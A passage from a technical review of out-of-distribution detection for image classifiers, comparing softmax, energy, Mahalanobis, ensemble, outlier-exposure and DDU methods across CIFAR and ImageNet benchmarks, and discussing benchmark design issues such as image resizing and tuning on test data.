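The distinction corresponds to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image itself, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and well-trained networks should agree that it is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, which may lead the networks to extrapolate differently. Mutual information is meant to isolate the epistemic part, which seems more relevant to OOD detection. It fails when all the networks make the same confident mistake, which is quite possible because they share their training data and usually their architecture.

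An ensemble needs no OOD images, but it multiplies the cost of training, and of every prediction, by $M$.

### Training on sample OOD images

Outlier exposure trains or fine-tunes the network on an extra collection of OOD images as well as ID images, and penalises confident outputs on the OOD images. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that raises the energy of the extra images and lowers that of ID images. Their extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, with the CIFAR images removed. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the average ID-positive FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version, compared with 51.0% for the softmax score on the original network.

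These gains are much larger than any produced by changing the score on the same network. However, Li and colleagues note that such methods are sensitive to the choice of outliers and that the training outliers must not share classes with the OOD test images.

| Method | Extra training | OOD images | Extra work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, entropy, maximum logit, energy | None | None | Almost none |
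| ODIN | None | For tuning, in the original version | One backward and one forward pass |
| Mahalanobis | None, but one pass over the training set | None for the plain version | Distance to each class mean |
| Nearest neighbour | None, but one pass over the training set | None for the score itself | Search through stored vectors |
| Deep ensemble | $M - 1$ further networks | None | $M - 1$ forward passes |
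| Outlier exposure | Training or fine-tuning on extra images | Required | None |

### The scores in comparisons of 2025 and 2026

The older results are hard to compare because each group trained its own networks. For the maximum softmax score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Lee and colleagues report an ID-positive FPR95 of 67.5%, Liu and colleagues 48.5%, and Sun and colleagues 59.7%. These figures differ by up to 19 percentage points, which is as much as many claimed improvements.

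Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare a new detector with most of the scores above on the OpenOOD benchmark datasets. They copied the baseline figures from an OpenOOD paper, so these rows show what a 2026 method has to beat but aren't new measurements. Each entry is an AUROC in percent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

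| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.83 | 78.60 | 87.41 | 81.55 | 84.35 |
| ODIN | 86.26 | 79.49 | 87.13 | 83.58 | 84.12 |
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 | 85.42 |
| Maximum logit | 89.90 | 80.14 | 87.83 | 84.33 | 85.55 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.88 | 65.82 | 69.60 | 66.72 | 72.51 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.40 | 82.00 | 85.86 | 82.63 | 85.47 |
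| Nearest neighbour | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 | 86.23 |

Nearest-neighbour distance has the best average, but it leads maximum softmax by less than two points and falls behind energy and maximum logit on ImageNet-1K. ODIN, which had strong results in 2017, scores slightly below the baseline it was designed to improve. Energy and maximum logit never differ by more than about 0.3 points, as their formulas would suggest. The best variant that Park and colleagues propose averages 87.91%, so scores on this benchmark have risen about 3.6 points in the ten years since the 2016 baseline, at least among methods that don't change the trained network. The comparison doesn't include deep ensembles.

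The plain Mahalanobis distance has performed worst. Relative Mahalanobis recovers most of the lost performance by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, which removes variation unrelated to class. *MM++* (2026) describes other variants that first scale the features to length one.

Energy also loses its early advantage in FPR95. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report 48.24% for energy and 37.21% for maximum softmax, whereas Liu and colleagues found a lower FPR95 for energy. The two studies use different networks and OOD datasets. They may also define the positive class differently, since it is ID for Liu and colleagues but OOD in the OpenOOD edition of Zhang and colleagues.

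Small changes to the features can matter as much as the choice of score. When Park and colleagues scaled the feature vectors to length one before the final layer, the AUROC of maximum softmax on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.83% to 92.01%, almost level with nearest-neighbour distance. On ImageNet-200, the same scaling lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 87.51% to 64.92%.

*CORE* (2026) finds that scores computed from the logits are the most consistent across architectures, and that feature-based scores show the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers. For nearest-neighbour distance, one suggested cause of this gap is that in high-dimensional spaces a few training vectors become the nearest neighbours of many others, which makes OOD images look deceptively close.

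Two recent papers report limits on how far these results generalise. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scores applied to an already trained classifier often stop improving when the OOD images resemble the ID classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) finds that these scores perform worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans. CIFAR and ImageNet don't cover this case.

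Much current research has moved to models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, so a detector can compare an image with class names as well as with other images. The older scores are still in use. Ye and colleagues use the energy score as their default, and *SABRE* (2026) calls maximum softmax the earliest and still most-cited score of its kind.

Maximum softmax is also worth keeping in practice because, according to *VOLTA* (2026), many methods that beat it at detecting OOD images are worse at distinguishing a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on ID images. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested both tasks, but an OOD benchmark scores only OOD detection. A method can therefore rank above maximum softmax and still be less useful for telling when the classifier is wrong.

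## A 2020 benchmark that tested image resizing, tuning data and runtime

The design of a benchmark also affects which detector performs best. Some design choices, such as how to shrink a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, look too minor for most papers to discuss. Cottier's 2020 thesis gives reasons for these choices and tests some of them.

### Other datasets and held-out classes

The benchmark has two kinds of task. In the first, the OOD images come from other datasets, as in most of the comparisons above. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the OOD images are house numbers from SVHN, scenes from LSUN, pictures of textures, CIFAR-100 images and two kinds of random noise. In the second, all the images come from one dataset, but the classifier trains on half of the classes and the other half count as OOD. Cottier drew ten random halves of the classes for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet,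 and trained a network on each half. The same networks were used for both tasks, so all the CIFAR-10 detection results come from classifiers trained on five classes instead of ten.

Ahmed and Courville (2019) made the main case for holding out classes in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. They argue that a classifier should tolerate a change of camera or image compression but flag an unfamiliar kind of object. Two datasets usually differ in both respects, so a detector can score well just by recognising how the images were collected. The datasets may also share classes. Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them.

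The benchmark holds out one class at a time, trains a classifier on the rest and averages the results over all the classes. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the test images are OOD, so random scores would give an average precision of about 10%. The maximum softmax score averaged 34.9%, ranging from 14.1% with automobiles held out to 49.1% with deer held out. On a set of six kinds of spider from ImageNet, it averaged 21.2%, where chance is 16.7%.

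A single dataset has biases too. People usually photograph ringneck snakes while holding them, so a detector could flag that class because of the hands in the photos. Ahmed and Courville therefore recommend many splits over one fixed split, which might favour a method that exploits such a bias.

Cottier considered this benchmark better motivated than most but saw two drawbacks. It needs one network per class, which would mean 200 networks for Tiny ImageNet, and the anomalies that matter in practice don't all belong to a single category. Holding out half the classes keeps the number at ten, although the groups are arbitrary. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv later applied a class-based test with graded difficulty to 525 ImageNet classifiers that others had trained, in *A framework for benchmarking Class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*.

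### How resizing changes the result

Ahmed and Courville supported their criticism with a deliberately crude detector that uses no class labels or neural network. It fits Gaussian distributions to the raw pixel values of the CIFAR-10 training images and treats low-density images as OOD. On the OOD images that the ODIN work had made standard, its average precision was 99.0% for Tiny ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size and 99.8% for shrunken LSUN scenes. Its average precision was only 58.1% on crops of LSUN scenes, but a simple measure of edge detail reached about 87.5% on those. They concluded that the existing benchmarks were trivial.

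Cottier rebuilt the detector and could reproduce the results on shrunken images only with one particular resizing method. For each colour channel $c$, the rebuilt detector computes the mean and the full covariance matrix of the $N$ training images:

$$m_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{c,i}, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_{c,i} - m_c)(x_{c,i} - m_c)^\top.$$

The covariance matrix records how the brightness of each pixel varies with that of every other pixel. The table gives average precision (%), averaged over eight OOD datasets, for four ways of resizing the images.

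| Training set | Bicubic | Bilinear | Box | Nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.2 | 40.1 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5 | 40.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.5 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 27.6 |
| SVHN | 98.5 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |

For CIFAR-10, switching from bilinear to nearest-neighbour resizing adds an average of 36.5 points across the eight OOD datasets, although the pictures show the same things. Four of those datasets (SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the two kinds of noise) are already the right size, so the other four must have gained about 73 points on average.

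The cause is probably the fine texture that each method leaves behind. To halve the width and height of an image, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel in four and drops the rest, so adjacent pixels in the small image can differ sharply. Bilinear resizing blends nearby pixels and gives a smoother image. Take the difference between two adjacent pixels, and suppose it has variance $\sigma^2$ in the training images and $s^2$ in the test images, with the same mean. The average contribution of this difference to a Gaussian detector's score is

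$$\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, new images that resemble the training data contribute 0.5 on average. Jagged images with $s^2 = 2$ contribute 1.0, so the detector correctly ranks them as less familiar. Smooth images with $s^2 = 0.5$ contribute only 0.25, so the detector ranks them as more familiar than the images it was fitted to.

In Cottier's main experiments, the Gaussian detector for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 1.4% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so in nearly every pair it ranked the house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 image. It scored 100% on both kinds of noise, which raised its average AUROC to 64.6%. Without the noise, the average would be about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. A Gaussian detector for SVHN easily flags nearly everything else, so Cottier dropped SVHN as a training set.

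A detector can appear to detect unfamiliar content when it has only detected the method used to shrink the images. That can't help in deployment, because a system has to resize every incoming image before it can determine whether the image is OOD. Cottier therefore processed ID and OOD images identically, using bicubic resizing with the CIFAR datasets (probably the original method, though this is unconfirmed) and bilinear resizing with Tiny ImageNet.

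This considerably weakens the claim that tests with separate datasets are trivial. With consistent resizing, the Gaussian detector is far from solving the CIFAR tasks, and Cottier blames the earlier results on how ODIN's creators prepared their images. But resizing can't explain why Ahmed and Courville's detector also reached 96.8% on Tiny ImageNet crops, which nobody had shrunk for the test. Their argument about which changes a detector should flag also doesn't depend on the Gaussian result.

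Cottier varied the resizing only for the Gaussian detector. The experiment shows that a detector can exploit the traces, but it doesn't measure how much neural networks do. Held-out classes avoid the problem because all the images were processed the same way. On those tasks the Gaussian detector performs at chance in both studies, with an average precision of 11.2% for Ahmed and Courville and an AUROC of 49.1% for Cottier.

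### Choosing settings without seeing the test

ODIN was tuned on the same OOD datasets it was tested on. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reports that most methods of the time also relied on images from their test datasets. Such tests measure how well a detector handles OOD images that someone anticipated, but in use it must handle images that nobody anticipated.

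Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) showed how misleading this can be in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained an ordinary two-class network to separate one dataset from another, and it was almost always right on new images from the same two datasets. When they replaced the second dataset with a third that the network had never seen, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

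They address this by rotating the datasets. They take the ID images from one dataset, use a second to choose the settings and threshold, and take the OOD test images from a third. They repeated this for all 308 compatible combinations and averaged the accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger images but stayed below 80%. Comparing raw pixels with the nearest training image beat both the softmax score and a deep ensemble on average, mostly because it did well on small, simple images.

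Rotation removes the advantage of tuning on the test data and prevents any single validation set from deciding the final average. But each run still depends on one validation set, and the whole collection of datasets may be unrepresentative. Cottier cites Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, as evidence of this. By Cottier's account, they ran the rotating benchmark on medical images and found roughly the reverse of the earlier ranking of methods. This is a serious warning against choosing a medical detector from results on CIFAR. It is weaker evidence against rotation itself, because the training and test images changed along with the validation sets. Any benchmark built on everyday photographs might have the same problem.

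Another option is to tune on a large collection of OOD images that shares nothing with the test datasets. According to Cottier, Meinke and Hein did this in work published in 2020. Tuning this way is simpler than using rotation, and a company that knows roughly what its system will encounter should use that knowledge. In a general benchmark, however, the result may depend on how closely the tuning images resemble the test sets.

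Cottier instead made validation images by distorting the training images, a method borrowed from work on outlier exposure. The distortions include averaging pairs of images, shuffling patches, severe pixelation, shifting or inverting the colours, and adding speckle. The validation set also includes uniform noise. The method needs no additional dataset and requires few assumptions about later OOD images.

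Doing well on distorted images may not carry over to real ones, and it didn't for the thesis's own method, TwinNet. On the distorted images, an ensemble of eight TwinNets had an average precision of 56.3%, against 55.1% for the plain network's softmax score. On the actual CIFAR-10 tests with other datasets, the ensemble did worse, with 55.7% against 58.1%. Distorted images make a fair validation set, but they were a poor guide to choosing between these two methods.

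Ahmed and Courville avoided tuning ODIN by fixing its settings at commonly used values. With those settings, its average precision on held-out CIFAR-10 classes was 36.6%, less than two points above maximum softmax. The common values presumably come from earlier tuning, so this doesn't entirely remove the problem.

### Detection results

Cottier compared the softmax score of a plain network with the Gaussian detector and four other methods:

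- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, runs each image through it several times and averages the predictions.
- Random Prior trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights, and treats a large imitation error as a sign of an OOD image.
- RotNet trains the classifier to recognise whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees as well as to name its class. Its score combines the class probabilities with the error in recognising the rotation.
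- TwinNet is an ensemble of partly random networks.

The table gives the AUROC in percent. "Other" means OOD images from other datasets and "held-out" means the missing half of the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, other | CIFAR-10, held-out | CIFAR-100, other | CIFAR-100, held-out | Tiny ImageNet, other | Tiny ImageNet, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on pixels | 64.6 | 49.1 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
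| Plain network | 88.4 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 67.4 | 72.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| Random Prior | 50.3 | 45.2 | – | – | – | – |
| RotNet | 97.5 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 78.6 | – | – |
| TwinNet ensemble | 86.8 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 53.8 | 64.5 |

RotNet is clearly the best on average, but its lead depends on the OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it scored 95.6% on house numbers, compared with 84.7% for the plain network, but 76.7% compared with 77.6% on CIFAR-10 images, which resemble the training images most. RotNet also made fewer classification mistakes than the plain network but was worse at identifying them.

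Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than the plain network when the OOD images came from other datasets, and slightly better when they came from held-out classes. This difference may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about the method. Random Prior flagged new ID images almost as readily as OOD ones, because it responded to any image that was not in the training set.

AUROC depended heavily on which classes were held out. Across the ten CIFAR-10 splits, it ranged from 74.2% to 87.5% for the plain network and from 75.7% to 96.7% for RotNet. RotNet scored higher on nine splits and seven points lower on the other, so testing on only one split could have reversed the ranking.

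Every neural method got worse as the number of classes grew and, with Tiny ImageNet, as the images got larger. The plain network's average precision at detecting images from other datasets fell from 58.1% when trained on CIFAR-10 to 41.6% on CIFAR-100 and 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Chance is about 17% in all three cases. The network trained on Tiny ImageNet couldn't tell noise from photographs, with AUROCs of 50.7% and 49.4% for the two kinds of noise. The main text of the thesis reports that these classifiers scored below chance on noise, but the appendix lists the figures it quotes under Monte Carlo dropout.

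### TwinNet and the cost of running a detector

TwinNet starts from a trained network A and a second network B with random weights. The ReLU in an ordinary network multiplies each value $h$ by $H(h)$, which is 1 if $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise. TwinNet lets A decide which values in B to keep:

$$h_B \cdot H(h_A).$$

Only B's last layer is trained. In an early trial on CIFAR-10, B reached 17% accuracy. Copying A's batch normalisation parameters, which rescale the values between layers, raised accuracy to 95%, though most of B's weights were still random.

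B needs 10 epochs instead of 100, but each takes almost twice as long, so training B takes a little under a fifth of the usual time. The ensemble has eight such components, and A must be trained first, so the total training time is roughly two and a half times that of the plain network. Cottier doesn't recommend the ensemble, which did worse than the plain network on every dataset except in the held-out task on CIFAR-10, where it led by 0.6 points of AUROC.

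Cottier also timed the methods, which few studies of OOD detection had done. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images took 10.7 milliseconds with the plain network, 22.3 with RotNet, 544 with TwinNet and 873 with Monte Carlo dropout. By these figures, TwinNet was 51 times as slow as the plain network and dropout 82 times, but these ratios look exaggerated. Monte Carlo dropout used about twenty passes through the same network, which at 10.7 milliseconds each should have taken about 214. The plain network's time also stayed the same on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, while the time for dropout nearly quadrupled. This could be because the timer stopped before the graphics processor had finished. If so, the true ratios were probably about 12 for TwinNet and 20 for dropout. Running the ensemble members or the dropout passes in parallel would shorten the wait.

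The results come from one network architecture and small images, and the comparison leaves out ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, outlier exposure and ordinary deep ensembles. Cottier also trained each network only once, because repeated runs would have taken too much computation. The standard deviations in the thesis, mostly 0.1 points or less for AUROC, come from drawing different random subsets of the test scores, so they don't show how much the results would change with retraining. RotNet's nine-point lead on CIFAR-10 would probably remain, but the 1.6-point gap between the plain network and TwinNet might not.

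## The Deep Deterministic Uncertainty comparison

Cottier trained each network only once. The following year, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues released *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which averaged its results over 25 training runs. They tried both to rank detectors and to explain why some of them work. They started from two methods, DUQ and SNGP, which had come close to deep ensembles at detecting OOD images while using one network and one forward pass per image.

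DUQ and SNGP each replace the softmax output layer with a special one and constrain the feature space during training. Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers were necessary. If the methods' performance comes mostly from the constraint, an ordinary softmax classifier with constrained features should do as well, given a simple score computed from those features. They built such a classifier, named the method Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), and reported that it beat both DUQ and SNGP. The work first appeared in 2021 and was published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023.

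### DUQ and SNGP

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It keeps one reference point per class, the centroid $e_c$, and measures how close an image's features are to it:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\,\phi(x) - e_c\rVert_2^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

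Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix for class $c$, $n$ is the length of the centroid vector, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. The classifier picks the class with the largest $K_c$. If that value is small, the image counts as unfamiliar. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the value used for CIFAR-10, a mean squared difference of 0.01 gives a closeness of 0.61 and one of 0.1 gives 0.007. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values don't have to add up to one, so they can all be small for the same image.

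DUQ also adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Bigr\rVert_2^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty grows when the output responds too strongly or too weakly to changes in the pixels. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DUQ's AUROC was 92.7% with the penalty and 86.1% without it. An ordinary softmax network with the same architecture reached 90.6%, so the special output layer on its own made detection worse, which fits the idea that the constraint matters most. The evidence is less clear on simpler images. With clothing images as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, the AUROC was 94.8% without the penalty and 93.2% with the penalty at the strength used for CIFAR-10.

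Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Its output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty about a new point grows with the point's distance from the training data. SNGP averages the softmax probabilities over the plausible values of the logits. The range of plausible values is wide far from the training features, which makes the averaged probabilities more even. SNGP constrains the features with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its inputs.

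The SNGP experiments tested each change separately, using a Wide-ResNet-28-10 (a 28-layer residual network with ten times the usual width) and ten random seeds. The table gives average precision in percent, and each column heading names the training set first.

| Network | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 78.1 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
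| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| Both (SNGP) | 99.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 80.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 78.0 |

The plain network's 78.1% looks suspiciously low, since it scored ten points higher against the same house-number images after training on the harder CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 columns are more informative. Neither change helped there on its own, but combining them added four to six points.

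The only alternative to the Gaussian process in that experiment was a score from the softmax output. Constrained features were not enough with this score, but that does not rule out the hypothesis of Mukhoti and colleagues, because nobody had tried a density score on the same features before DDU.

### Feature collapse and the two-sided condition

A network can give an OOD image nearly the same feature vector as a training image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this feature collapse. When it happens, no score computed from the feature vector can separate the two images.

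Classification training does nothing to prevent collapse and may encourage it. Suppose an input has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually close to zero, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats $(1, 1000)$ the same as $(1, 0)$. A doctor would want to know about the 1000 if $x_2$ were a medical measurement, but ignoring it would be correct if $x_2$ were the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels don't show which case applies, so a detector's sensitivity to such changes has to come from something else.

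DUQ and SNGP both try to make distances in feature space reflect distances between inputs. The condition has two sides:

$$K_L\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\le\; K_U\, d(x, x').$$

The lower bound, with $K_L > 0$, requires sensitivity, meaning that different inputs must get different features. The upper bound requires smoothness, so a small change in the input can't move the features far. Smoothness alone doesn't prevent collapse, since a network that gives every image the same feature vector is smooth.

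Residual connections offer a way to get both. A residual block adds its input to the result of some layers, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose that $g$ can change by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha < 1$. Then

$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

because $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference that the connection carries forward. With $L$ blocks in a row, the bounds become $(1-\alpha)^L$ and $(1+\alpha)^L$.

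Spectral normalisation is meant to keep $\alpha$ small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. At each training step, the procedure computes an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of this norm and, if $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, multiplies the whole matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. With a limit of 1, a matrix that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1 would end up with factors of 1 and 0.25. Because the procedure only reduces stretching, sensitivity has to come from the residual connection.

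This guarantee is much weaker in practice than it sounds. Even with $\alpha = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or enlarge it 58 times. Liu, Lin and colleagues also found that convolutional layers performed well only with a looser limit than the theory assumes, and they wondered whether some other mechanism was at work. Mukhoti and colleagues set $c$ to 3 in one experiment, and that value gives no positive lower bound.

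A more basic problem is that the lower bound can't hold for all possible pixel values. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the feature vector of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640, and no continuous function can map a 3,072-dimensional space into 640 dimensions without giving some different inputs the same output. At best the bound holds among the images people care about, and whether it does has to be tested. DUQ's penalty has no firmer justification. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation for it speculative, since the features could still collapse in directions the penalty doesn't constrain.

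### DDU step by step

DDU uses no OOD images at any point.

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with cross-entropy, using an architecture with residual connections and applying spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training images through the finished network once. For each class $y$, compute the mean $\mu_y$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$ of the feature vectors, and the class's share of the training set, $q(y)$.
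3. For a new image, compute the feature vector $z = \phi(x)$ and its density under the fitted Gaussians:

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\,q(y), \qquad q(z \mid y) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

4. If the density is low, treat the image as OOD and disregard the softmax output. If it is high, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the image is ambiguous between classes.

The detection score is $S_{\text{DDU}}(x) = -\log q(z)$. Step 1 includes two changes to the residual blocks that are easy to miss because the paper elsewhere describes spectral normalisation as the only change to the architecture. When an ordinary block shrinks the image, its shortcut reads one position in each 2×2 square, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues average all four. They also replace the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Both changes are meant to preserve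 more information about the input.

DDU is a close relative of the Mahalanobis score. For one class with $d$ features,

$$-\log q(z \mid y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(z-\mu_y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_y + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. If all classes shared one covariance matrix, as in Lee and colleagues' method, the other two terms would be the same for every class and every image, so they would not affect the ranking. With a separate matrix for each class, a given distance counts for more in a class whose features vary little.

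A one-dimensional example shows how density and classifier confidence can differ. If two equally common classes have feature means of −2 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier's log-odds for the second class are $16z$.

| Feature value | Log density | Probability of the likelier class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 2$ | −0.9 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| $z = 0$ | −8.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
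| $z = 6$ | −32.9 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

At $z = 6$ the image lies eight standard deviations from the nearer mean, which lowers the log density by $8^2/2 = 32$. But the classifier is even more certain than at $z = 2$, because the image is further from the class boundary. The image can therefore be detected as out-of-distribution by its low density, but not by its entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest a threshold that 99% of the training images exceed, which here is a log density of about −4.2. The image in the middle row, exactly between the classes, falls below this threshold, so DDU would report it as OOD rather than ambiguous. DDU can separate ambiguous images from OOD images as intended only if the training set contains enough ambiguous images to widen the Gaussians, or if the network places ambiguous images closer to a class mean than in this example.

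Mukhoti and colleagues show that one set of Gaussians generally can't give both the best density estimate and the best class probabilities, because these require maximising different quantities. On CIFAR-10, classifying with the Gaussians instead of the softmax barely changed accuracy (95.88% against 95.97%) but raised the calibration error from 2.23% to 4.12%.

The Deep Deterministic Uncertainty paper also checked that density rises as the training set grows, as it should if it measures epistemic uncertainty. For networks trained on 10%, 20% and all of CIFAR-10, the average log density of the test images was −1,715, −1,290 and −325, while the average softmax entropy stayed between 0.23 and 0.32. Density rose as expected, but comparing densities between networks is risky because each network has its own feature space. Doubling every feature would leave the ranking of images by density unchanged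 but lower each log density by $d \log 2$, where $d$ is the number of features, or 355 for a network with 512 features.

### The main results

The main comparison uses a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The softmax networks were trained for 350 epochs, while DUQ and SNGP used the SNGP training set-up with settings from their own papers. The ensemble has five networks. Each entry is an AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 runs, with the training set named first.

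| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| Energy | 94.56 | 88.89 | 88.11 | 78.00 | 81.33 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 | – | – |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 | 79.54 | 82.95 |
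| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 | 77.00 | 82.82 |

DUQ has no results for CIFAR-100 because its training did not converge there.

Among single-network methods, DDU has the highest AUROC in every column. Its lead over SNGP ranges from 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet. Results against the ensemble are mixed. The two are practically tied on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the ensemble leads by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the OOD dataset that most resembles CIFAR-10. DDU's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.97%, almost the same as the plain network's 95.98%, while the ensemble reaches 96.59%.

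The most striking figure is DDU's eight-point lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, but that lead depends on the architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other networks. The table gives the better of the ensemble's two scores.

| Architecture, CIFAR-100 / SVHN | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 77.42 | 85.71 | 87.53 | 79.54 |
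| ResNet-50 | 81.32 | 82.50 | 87.34 | 84.24 |
| ResNet-110 | 82.04 | 83.94 | 88.66 | 85.11 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.86 | 85.00 | 88.44 | 88.36 |

DDU's scores stay within about 1.3 points across the four networks, while softmax entropy's vary by more than eight. With a DenseNet, DDU and the ensemble perform equally well, so DDU's large lead in the main table comes mostly from an architecture on which the softmax scores do badly. DDU's consistency across networks is arguably a better result than that lead, although the average over 25 runs doesn't show how bad a single run can be.

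The comparison may be slightly unfair to SNGP because Mukhoti and colleagues scored its outputs by entropy, whereas Liu, Lin and colleagues used the Dempster-Shafer metric after finding that it worked better for networks of this kind. In the main table, SNGP does a little worse than plain softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is surprising because SNGP had beaten deep ensembles on the same pair of datasets in its own paper. The two papers also differ in their evaluation metric and training details, so the choice of score may explain only part of the result.

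Another set of tests treats as OOD CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, fog, noise and similar distortions at five levels of intensity. Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU also did best among the single-network methods on these tests. But the corrupted images still show the ten CIFAR-10 classes. By Ahmed and Courville's argument, a good classifier should tolerate mild fog, so a high AUROC on this test isn't obviously desirable.

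### Where the improvement comes from

DDU differs from a plain softmax network in its score and its spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues separated the effects of the two with ablations, adding or removing one component at a time. All the networks below are Wide-ResNets, so they all have residual connections.

| Network and score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
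|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| Plain, density | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 | 87.54 | 78.13 |
| Normalised, softmax entropy | 94.05 | 90.02 | 89.07 | 85.37 | 82.57 |
| Normalised, density (DDU) | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
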